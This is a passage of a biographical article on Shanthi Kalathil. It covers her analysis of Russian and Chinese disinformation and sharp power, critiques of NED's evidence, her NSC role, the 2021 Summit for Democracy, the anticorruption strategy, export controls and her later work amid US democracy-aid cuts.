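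A Russian operation might publish a story through an invented person or a website posing as independent media. Sympathetic outlets then repeat the story, and each repetition makes it look better sourced. Stanford researchers call this narrative laundering. Other accounts post the same opinion repeatedly so that it seems popular. In Turkey, pro-Russian operations also used accurate information stripped of its context, which gives fact-checkers little to correct.

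Other governments used similar tools. Iranian accounts mostly exaggerated the country's moral authority and played down its repression. Saudi accounts harassed critics. In December 2019, Twitter removed 88,000 accounts managed by Smaat, a Saudi marketing company that mixed advertising with political attacks.

China had relied more on official media, but during the pandemic it borrowed some Russian methods. A Chinese medical team landed in Rome in March 2020. One analysis found that bots, or automated accounts, produced nearly half the tweets with the hashtag "Go China, go Italy" between 11 and 23 March. Bots and official Chinese accounts also shared a misleading video of Italians supposedly chanting their thanks from their windows.

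Kalathil wrote that discrediting democracy had become "radically cheaper". She gave no figures, but the changes she described make this plausible. Governments no longer needed a foreign editor's help to reach the public. Social media platforms rewarded sensational posts and collected the personal data needed to target particular people, and anyone could buy fake followers and likes. Platforms had also taken the revenue that once paid for local journalism. The outlets that survived had to compete with state-funded ones that did not need to make a profit.

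Kalathil wanted platforms to do more against fake accounts, but worried that making them liable for what users said would chill speech. She preferred changes to the platforms' design and discussed proposals by Karen Kornbluh and Ellen Goodman for clearer labels, limits on forwarding, and prompts to read an article before sharing it. New privacy laws would make people harder to target. She also supported labelling authoritarian state media, as the Commission had recommended in 2017. Teaching people to spot disinformation would help, but many would still believe whatever suited their politics.

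This plan's weakness is that it divides the work among governments, companies, newsrooms and civic groups without saying who should coordinate them or pay for it. It also relies heavily on companies' goodwill. Twitter began labelling state media accounts in August 2020 and dropped the labels in April 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company.

### Statements on artificial intelligence

Kalathil said little about AI in these years, and most of it concerned Chinese companies and surveillance. Her main remarks come from a December 2017 hearing, published as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *The Long Arm of China* (2018). She compared the Chinese internet to a walled garden, where the gardener lets some flowers bloom and pulls up the weeds, and said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to bring the rest of the world inside. Facial recognition helped maintain the wall within China,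 which had an estimated 170 million surveillance cameras, many with the technology, and planned to add another 400 million within three years.

Kalathil gave iFlytek as an example of an AI company that served the government's surveillance aims while making deals with foreign firms such as Volkswagen. Congress had worried for years about American companies assisting censorship in China. She said it should now also ask whether Chinese companies would bring censorship and surveillance abroad as they expanded. As evidence, she cited a finding about the messaging app WeChat by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. WeChat kept censoring accounts registered in China after their owners left the country, and did not tell them. The question has since become relevant to AI too, because chatbots from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have avoided subjects like Tiananmen when foreigners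 asked about them.

After the hearing, Senator Marco Rubio asked in writing how American companies could cooperate with China on AI and internet forums without helping repression. Kalathil replied that technology companies in general should face direct questions and adopt stricter voluntary principles. Her model was the Global Network Initiative, whose members submit to independent assessments. Companies and human rights groups formed it after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that led to the jailing of two writers. The *PRISM* article discusses bots and algorithms but makes no argument about AI.

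On the podcast, the views on AI came from the guests. Polyakova discussed how authoritarian regimes used AI to control debate at home and disrupt democracy abroad. In Power 3.0's *New Frontiers in Digital Censorship*, the historian Glenn Tiffert treated AI as one of several technologies changing the global information environment.

### Effort and influence

One objection to this body of work is that it infers influence from effort and spending. In *Beijing's Global Media Offensive* (2022), Joshua Kurlantzick of the Council on Foreign Relations found that China's campaign had mixed results. Chinese state television and radio had won few viewers and listeners in many countries despite lavish funding. Xinhua did better by getting foreign outlets to carry its stories, and owners friendly to Beijing controlled much of the Chinese-language press abroad.

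Some of NED's evidence is open to this objection. NED's president, Carl Gershman, told Congress that China spent an estimated $10–15 billion on sharp power, according to Democracy Digest's *China’s ‘sharp power’ obscures ‘cultural genocide’ in Tibet*. Kalathil cited the 77 million followers of a Chinese state broadcaster's Facebook page as evidence of growing credibility and reach. A large budget shows only that a government is trying, and people who follow a page may never read it or believe it.

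Kalathil had already acknowledged to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that the supplements Chinese state media placed in American newspapers had not been "hugely successful". She thought partnerships with foreign companies and institutions mattered more, which fits what Kurlantzick found about Xinhua.

In the *PRISM* article, Kalathil also acknowledged that researchers were still working out how to measure the impact of online operations, and in the meantime she relied on correlations. For example, China had spread its messages widely in Serbia, and four in ten Serbs thought it was the country's biggest donor, when the biggest was the European Union. She took that figure from a tweet. Serbia's own leaders were also praising China loudly at the time, so the figure cannot be used to separate China's influence from theirs. Her evidence about institutions that changed their decisions,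 such as Sony and Cambridge University Press, is much stronger than her evidence about public opinion.

### NED as a judge of foreign influence

The other objection is that NED, which uses American public money to affect politics abroad, is poorly placed to judge foreign influence. Allen Weinstein, who helped found it, said in 1991 that the CIA had once done much of the same work covertly. Russia banned NED as an "undesirable" organisation in 2015, and China announced sanctions against it in 2019 over the protests in Hong Kong. Chinese officials also said their media aid was ordinary diplomacy, like that of Western countries.

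Kalathil answered in her CIMA report that Western media aid allows journalists to criticise the donor, while the Chinese model leaves little room for criticism. At the House hearing, Yoho added that American influence was open, while much of China's was covert and coercive. His claim about American openness is broadly true of NED, which published lists of its grants but withheld the names of many recipients in China for their safety. It is not true of the American government as a whole. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts in 2020 and 2021 to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. The operation was under way when Kalathil's article on authoritarian tactics appeared.

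NED's funding is a better reason to question Kalathil's choice of cases than to reject her facts, which she took from leaked emails, newspapers and academic research. She included Saudi Arabia, an American partner. But an Oxford study she relied on named seven governments with sophisticated foreign influence operations, including India, which is also an American partner and has an elected government. Because her article was about authoritarian regimes, it mentions India only in that list.

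## The White House post and work since 2022

After NED, Kalathil advised Joe Biden's transition team on national security policy. In January 2021, shortly before the inauguration, the team named her the NSC's coordinator for democracy and human rights, The American Bazaar reported. She also became a deputy assistant to the president, the middle of three ranks for senior White House staff. She could now work inside government for the solidarity among democracies that she had recommended to Congress in 2018, but she had less power than her title might suggest.

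### What an NSC coordinator does

Under rules that Biden set in February 2021, NSC staff chaired committees of officials from the State Department, the Treasury and other departments. If a committee could not agree, the question went to the departments' deputy heads, then the cabinet secretaries and finally the president.

A coordinator could therefore decide what the departments discussed, who wrote the first draft and when it was due, but she could not award aid, impose sanctions or refuse an export licence. Those powers belonged to the departments, and Congress controlled their budgets. Several agencies worked on almost every policy from Kalathil's time in the post, so it is hard to tell how much she contributed to any of them.

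According to the USC Annenberg Center on Communication Leadership and Policy, Kalathil set up a new directorate and was the top NSC official coordinating policy on human rights and democratic resilience. Democratic resilience is the ability of democratic institutions and societies to withstand pressure, including foreign interference. Elliott Abrams had held an earlier NSC post in this area under George W. Bush, as senior director for democracy, human rights and international operations.

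Rob Berschinski, who came from the advocacy group Human Rights First, was the directorate's senior director and ranked one step below Kalathil. Human Rights First's *Senior VP of Policy Rob Berschinski Joins Biden Administration* describes the job as overseeing the office that coordinated policy on human rights, democratic norms and corruption. He probably ran the office from day to day while Kalathil set its direction and dealt with other senior officials. Harvard Kennedy School's *Rob Berschinski* credits him with organising and implementing the Summit for Democracy, which is compatible with the claim in Kalathil's biographies that she oversaw its organisation.

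The directorate contributed to China policy but did not lead it. An NSC spokesperson, Emily Horne, told Axios that work on China extended into nearly every directorate. Kurt Campbell's Indo-Pacific team was the largest regional team, and Laura Rosenberger was senior director for China. In December 2021, Politico overstated Kalathil's role by profiling her as the former journalist chosen to "confront China".

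A president can also undo such arrangements quickly. Donald Trump cut the NSC staff in May 2025. *After Mike Waltz Exit, Trump Slashes NSC Staff*, from the Institute for Global Affairs, cites a *New York Times* report that some teams would disappear and others merge.

### The Summit for Democracy

Biden had promised to hold a summit of democracies in his first year. Because of the pandemic it took place online, on 9 and 10 December 2021, with over 100 governments, along with activists, journalists and business leaders. Two days earlier, unnamed officials explained the plans to reporters in a White House call. The summit had three themes:

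- strengthening democracy and defending against authoritarianism;
- fighting corruption;
- promoting respect for human rights.

The programme combined speeches by heads of state with sessions on each theme. More than a dozen side events brought in mayors, members of parliament and trade unionists, because the organisers wanted to involve whole societies and not only national leaders. Amnesty International USA had asked for some of this in *Top Human Rights Priorities* (2021), a letter to Kalathil that March. It wanted a prominent place for campaigners at the summit and a separate track on internet shutdowns, with telecommunications companies taking part.

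The organisers asked each government to announce commitments under the three themes. A "year of action" would follow, then a second summit where leaders would report on progress. The commitments were not legally binding. When a reporter asked how anyone would enforce them, an official answered that governments would make the pledges public and civil society would hold leaders to them. Another official pointed to existing reviews, such as the United Nations' regular examination of each member's human rights record.

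The United States announced up to $424 million for the following year, subject to Congress. The largest item, up to $122 million, was for workers' rights and trade unions abroad. Up to $30 million was for a new International Fund for Public Interest Media, up to $9 million was for helping journalists fight defamation suits, and about $17.5 million was for defending elections. The media spending was similar to what Kalathil's World Bank manual had recommended, including legal defence funds and loans or other financial help for news organisations. But many people in the government worked on media aid, so the similarity does not show that she designed the spending.

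One announcement related to AI was a plan by the United States and Britain to offer prizes for technology that protects privacy. Entrants later built ways to train AI models on data held by several organisations without pooling it. The trial problems were detecting financial crime and forecasting infections during a pandemic.

### Disputes over the guest list

None of the eight countries in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* received an invitation. Most of the argument was about borderline countries. At the time, Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed three of the invited countries, Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo, as "not free". The Philippines was invited under Rodrigo Duterte, whose war on drugs had killed thousands of people. Poland was invited despite its dispute with the European Union over the independence of its courts,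 while Hungary was the only EU member left out. Pakistan was invited but declined.

Reporters on the White House call asked about Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro was alleging fraud in an election still a year away. An official replied that democracy is "about more than just a single leader", and that the summit could highlight good local work while urging national reform. This is a reasonable argument for inviting Brazil, but it also applies to Hungary, whose capital had an opposition mayor. The administration published no criteria that would explain why it invited Brazil and not Hungary, and strategic interests probably influenced some of the choices.

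China objected to the event, especially Taiwan's invitation, and published a paper claiming that China was its own kind of democracy. U.S. officials praised Taiwan's methods of countering disinformation and said its participation was consistent with the "One China" policy, under which the United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

That balance failed during the summit. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, showed a map that coloured Taiwan and China differently to indicate how much freedom each allowed. Tang's video soon disappeared, leaving only the sound. Reuters reported that the White House had wanted the video cut because the map might appear to treat Taiwan as a separate country. The State Department blamed confusion over screen-sharing, and the NSC denied ordering the cut. If Reuters was right, the summit's hosts censored a democratic government to avoid a quarrel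 over China, the kind of concession Kalathil had criticised publishers for making. There is no evidence that she was involved.

### Were the pledges kept?

Critics also thought the summit was too large and its pledges too vague to achieve much. So many leaders took part that most gave short recorded speeches. The officials who briefed reporters said one of the main aims was simply to put democracy "on the front burner", and that meeting online first would give governments more time to develop their commitments. This response addresses the complaint about size better than the one about vagueness, because governments could choose easy pledges for themselves.

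Governments made roughly 750 pledges by one count, but the pledges varied so much in ambition that a tally of those kept would mean little. The United States held the promised second summit in March 2023, with Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia as co-hosts. South Korea hosted a third in March 2024, which appears to have been the last.

The United States has a mixed record on its own commitments. In March 2023 Biden restricted federal agencies' use of commercial spyware that posed security risks or that foreign governments had misused. Officials had also promised that he would promote voting rights legislation at the summit, but it failed in the Senate in January 2022. Many of the new aid programmes ran through USAID, and those still operating when it closed in 2025 lost their funder.

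Some participating countries fared worse. Niger's prime minister spoke at a side event about how democracy helps development, and in July 2023 soldiers overthrew the government. No pledge made online could have prevented that, but the coup shows that participation was a poor guide to a democracy's prospects.

The administration could also be accused of inconsistency, partly because it had promised so much. Biden had called advancing democracy his "galvanizing mission", according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In February 2021 the administration published an intelligence finding that Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had approved the operation to capture or kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, but it did not sanction the prince. In January 2022 it withheld $130 million in military aid from Egypt over human rights, days after approving arms sales to Egypt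 worth about $2.5 billion.

Officials said on the summit call that the administration had criticised democratic governments publicly and privately when they violated rights. Outsiders cannot check the private criticism, and the claim does not cover Saudi Arabia or Egypt, which are not democracies. These decisions show the limits of Kalathil's post, because a human rights coordinator has no power to stop an arms sale beyond arguing against it.

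### The strategy on corruption

Kalathil's biographies also say she oversaw the development of the first United States Strategy on Countering Corruption, which the White House published on 6 December 2021. Biden had declared corruption a national security concern that June and given departments 200 days to review their efforts against it. The Forum had studied kleptocracy, or rule by officials who steal public money, while Kalathil led it.

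The strategy set out five areas of work: better coordination within the government, curbing illicit finance, punishing corrupt people, strengthening international agreements, and using diplomacy and aid against corruption. It described the United States as part of the problem. A foreign official who steals public money may hide it by buying an American house through a company that conceals the owner's name. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, said at the summit that there was a good argument that the United States was the best place to hide stolen money.

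That week the Treasury proposed rules requiring companies to report their real owners to a government register, which investigators could use to trace money through shell companies. It also began work on rules for property bought without a mortgage, since those purchases avoid the checks banks make. Congress had already ordered the register in a law passed in January 2021, and the strategy gave it political backing and a place in a wider plan.

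Companies began reporting to the register in January 2024. In March 2025 Trump's Treasury exempted American companies, which were almost all of those covered, and so removed most of the register's value. The Justice Department had disbanded its kleptocracy team the month before. Trump also paused enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials. Enforcement resumed in June under narrower guidelines. The strategy produced real changes for about three years, but a new administration could reverse many of them without asking Congress.

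### The export controls initiative

On the summit's second day, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, with support from Canada, France, the Netherlands and Britain. It concerned dual-use technology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, such as hacking tools that help police catch criminals but also let governments spy on journalists. The initiative addressed the spread of surveillance technology, a problem Kalathil had raised before Congress in 2017, but her biographies do not credit her with the initiative.

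Governments can require a licence before a company exports such a product. According to the White House announcement, the founders would write a voluntary code of conduct on applying human rights criteria to licensing decisions. They would also share information about risks and help other countries improve their export controls.

They published the code at the second summit in March 2023, a year after Kalathil left. The United States and about two dozen other governments endorsed it. They agreed to consider whether a buyer might use a product for serious human rights abuses, and to consult companies, researchers and campaigners. Each government made its own licensing decisions, and the code included no penalty for approving a harmful sale. In a 2021 letter to Kalathil, Amnesty had asked for more, including a ban on surveillance exports that carried a substantial risk of human rights violations.

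American controls had more force. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put four foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Two of them, the Israeli firms NSO Group and Candiru, had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against officials, journalists and activists. Israel, one of the most important exporters, did not endorse the code in 2023.

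### Work outside government

*Foreign Policy* reported on 9 February 2022 that Kalathil was leaving the White House after about a year in the post. She is the founder and principal of MDO Advisors, a firm that helps organisations plan for geopolitical risk.

Kalathil joined USC's Center on Communication Leadership and Policy in April 2023. The centre announced that she would develop a democracy programme in Washington covering democratic development, the information environment and national security. That May the Russian government responded to US sanctions by banning her and 499 other Americans from the country.

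Kalathil next led one of two initiatives on democratic resilience at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which Rosenberger had founded. The German Marshall Fund's *GMF Launches Project to Pioneer Novel Technologies that Strengthen Democratic Resilience* (2024) announced both initiatives, which had $1 million in funding from the Rockefeller Foundation. Kalathil's initiative focused on networks through which policymakers and civil society groups in different democracies would exchange methods of resisting foreign interference. Lindsay Gorman, the alliance's senior fellow for emerging technologies, led the other, on generative AI. Gorman's team wanted newsrooms to adopt tools that help readers check where an image or video came from, starting with Mexico's elections in June 2024.

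Gorman's half has produced more visible results. The German Marshall Fund's *Democratic by Design* describes a repository of content credentials, which are records of a file's origin and editing, and a hackathon on AI and democracy, both from 2024. The results of Kalathil's half are harder to identify, because a network may prove useful only when its members face a crisis. She had described the same difficulty in measuring results in her work on media aid. In the announcement, she spoke about connections among practitioners and left the remarks on AI to Gorman.

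Kalathil also co-wrote *Leading the Free World* with nine others, as part of a bipartisan task force at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report was published on 28 October 2024, eight days before the presidential election. According to the CNAS (2024) summary, the task force urged the next administration to expose human rights abuses, counter corruption, protect privacy and act against governments that threaten their critics abroad. It also proposed that democracies promise a collective, non-military response when a foreign state interferes in an election. This proposal extends Kalathil's earlier advice about collective defence from publishers and universities to governments.

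The report appears to be Kalathil's latest substantial public statement. She does not seem to have published or testified in 2025 or 2026 on AI or on the cuts to American democracy aid. In July 2026 Radio Free Asia's biography of her still listed her posts at MDO Advisors, USC and the Marshall Fund, but the biography is undated, so some of those posts may have ended.

### Two boards and the funding cuts

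In July 2022, Kalathil joined the board of Radio Free Asia, a private broadcaster that Congress funds to provide news in Asian countries without a free press. She said at the time that it had "filled a critical role in combating Chinese disinformation". She also sits on the board of the National Democratic Institute, which works with parties, parliaments and civic groups abroad and is one of four core institutes that NED supports. Her more recent profiles include both positions, though biographies and board lists can go out of date.

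In March 2025 Trump ordered deep cuts at the US Agency for Global Media, which passes federal money to Radio Free Asia. CSIS's *RFA and VOA Shutdown* reports that the broadcaster put hundreds of staff on unpaid leave and stopped all news production at the end of October. It had begun to recover by its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, when Radio Free Asia (2026) announced a plan to rebuild its operations and newsroom. A State Department inspector general has since found that the agency did not follow key practices when it made the cuts. Coats (2026) reported in *USAGM Agrees To Six Changes After Inspector General Review* that the agency agreed to six changes.

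The National Democratic Institute lost several sources of funding at once because it depended on USAID and the State Department as well as NED. After the aid freeze of January 2025, NED could not access its Treasury accounts. NPR (2025) reported that NED furloughed staff and stopped grants to roughly 1,800 groups in over 100 countries. The institute also cut staff.

The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) went to court and secured its 2025 funding, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). Early in 2026, both houses of Congress rejected attempts to end its funding, as Devex's *Conservative push to defund US democracy org falls flat for now* reports. This protects one of the institute's sources of money but does not replace what it used to receive from USAID. NED's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) still lists the institute among the core institutes.
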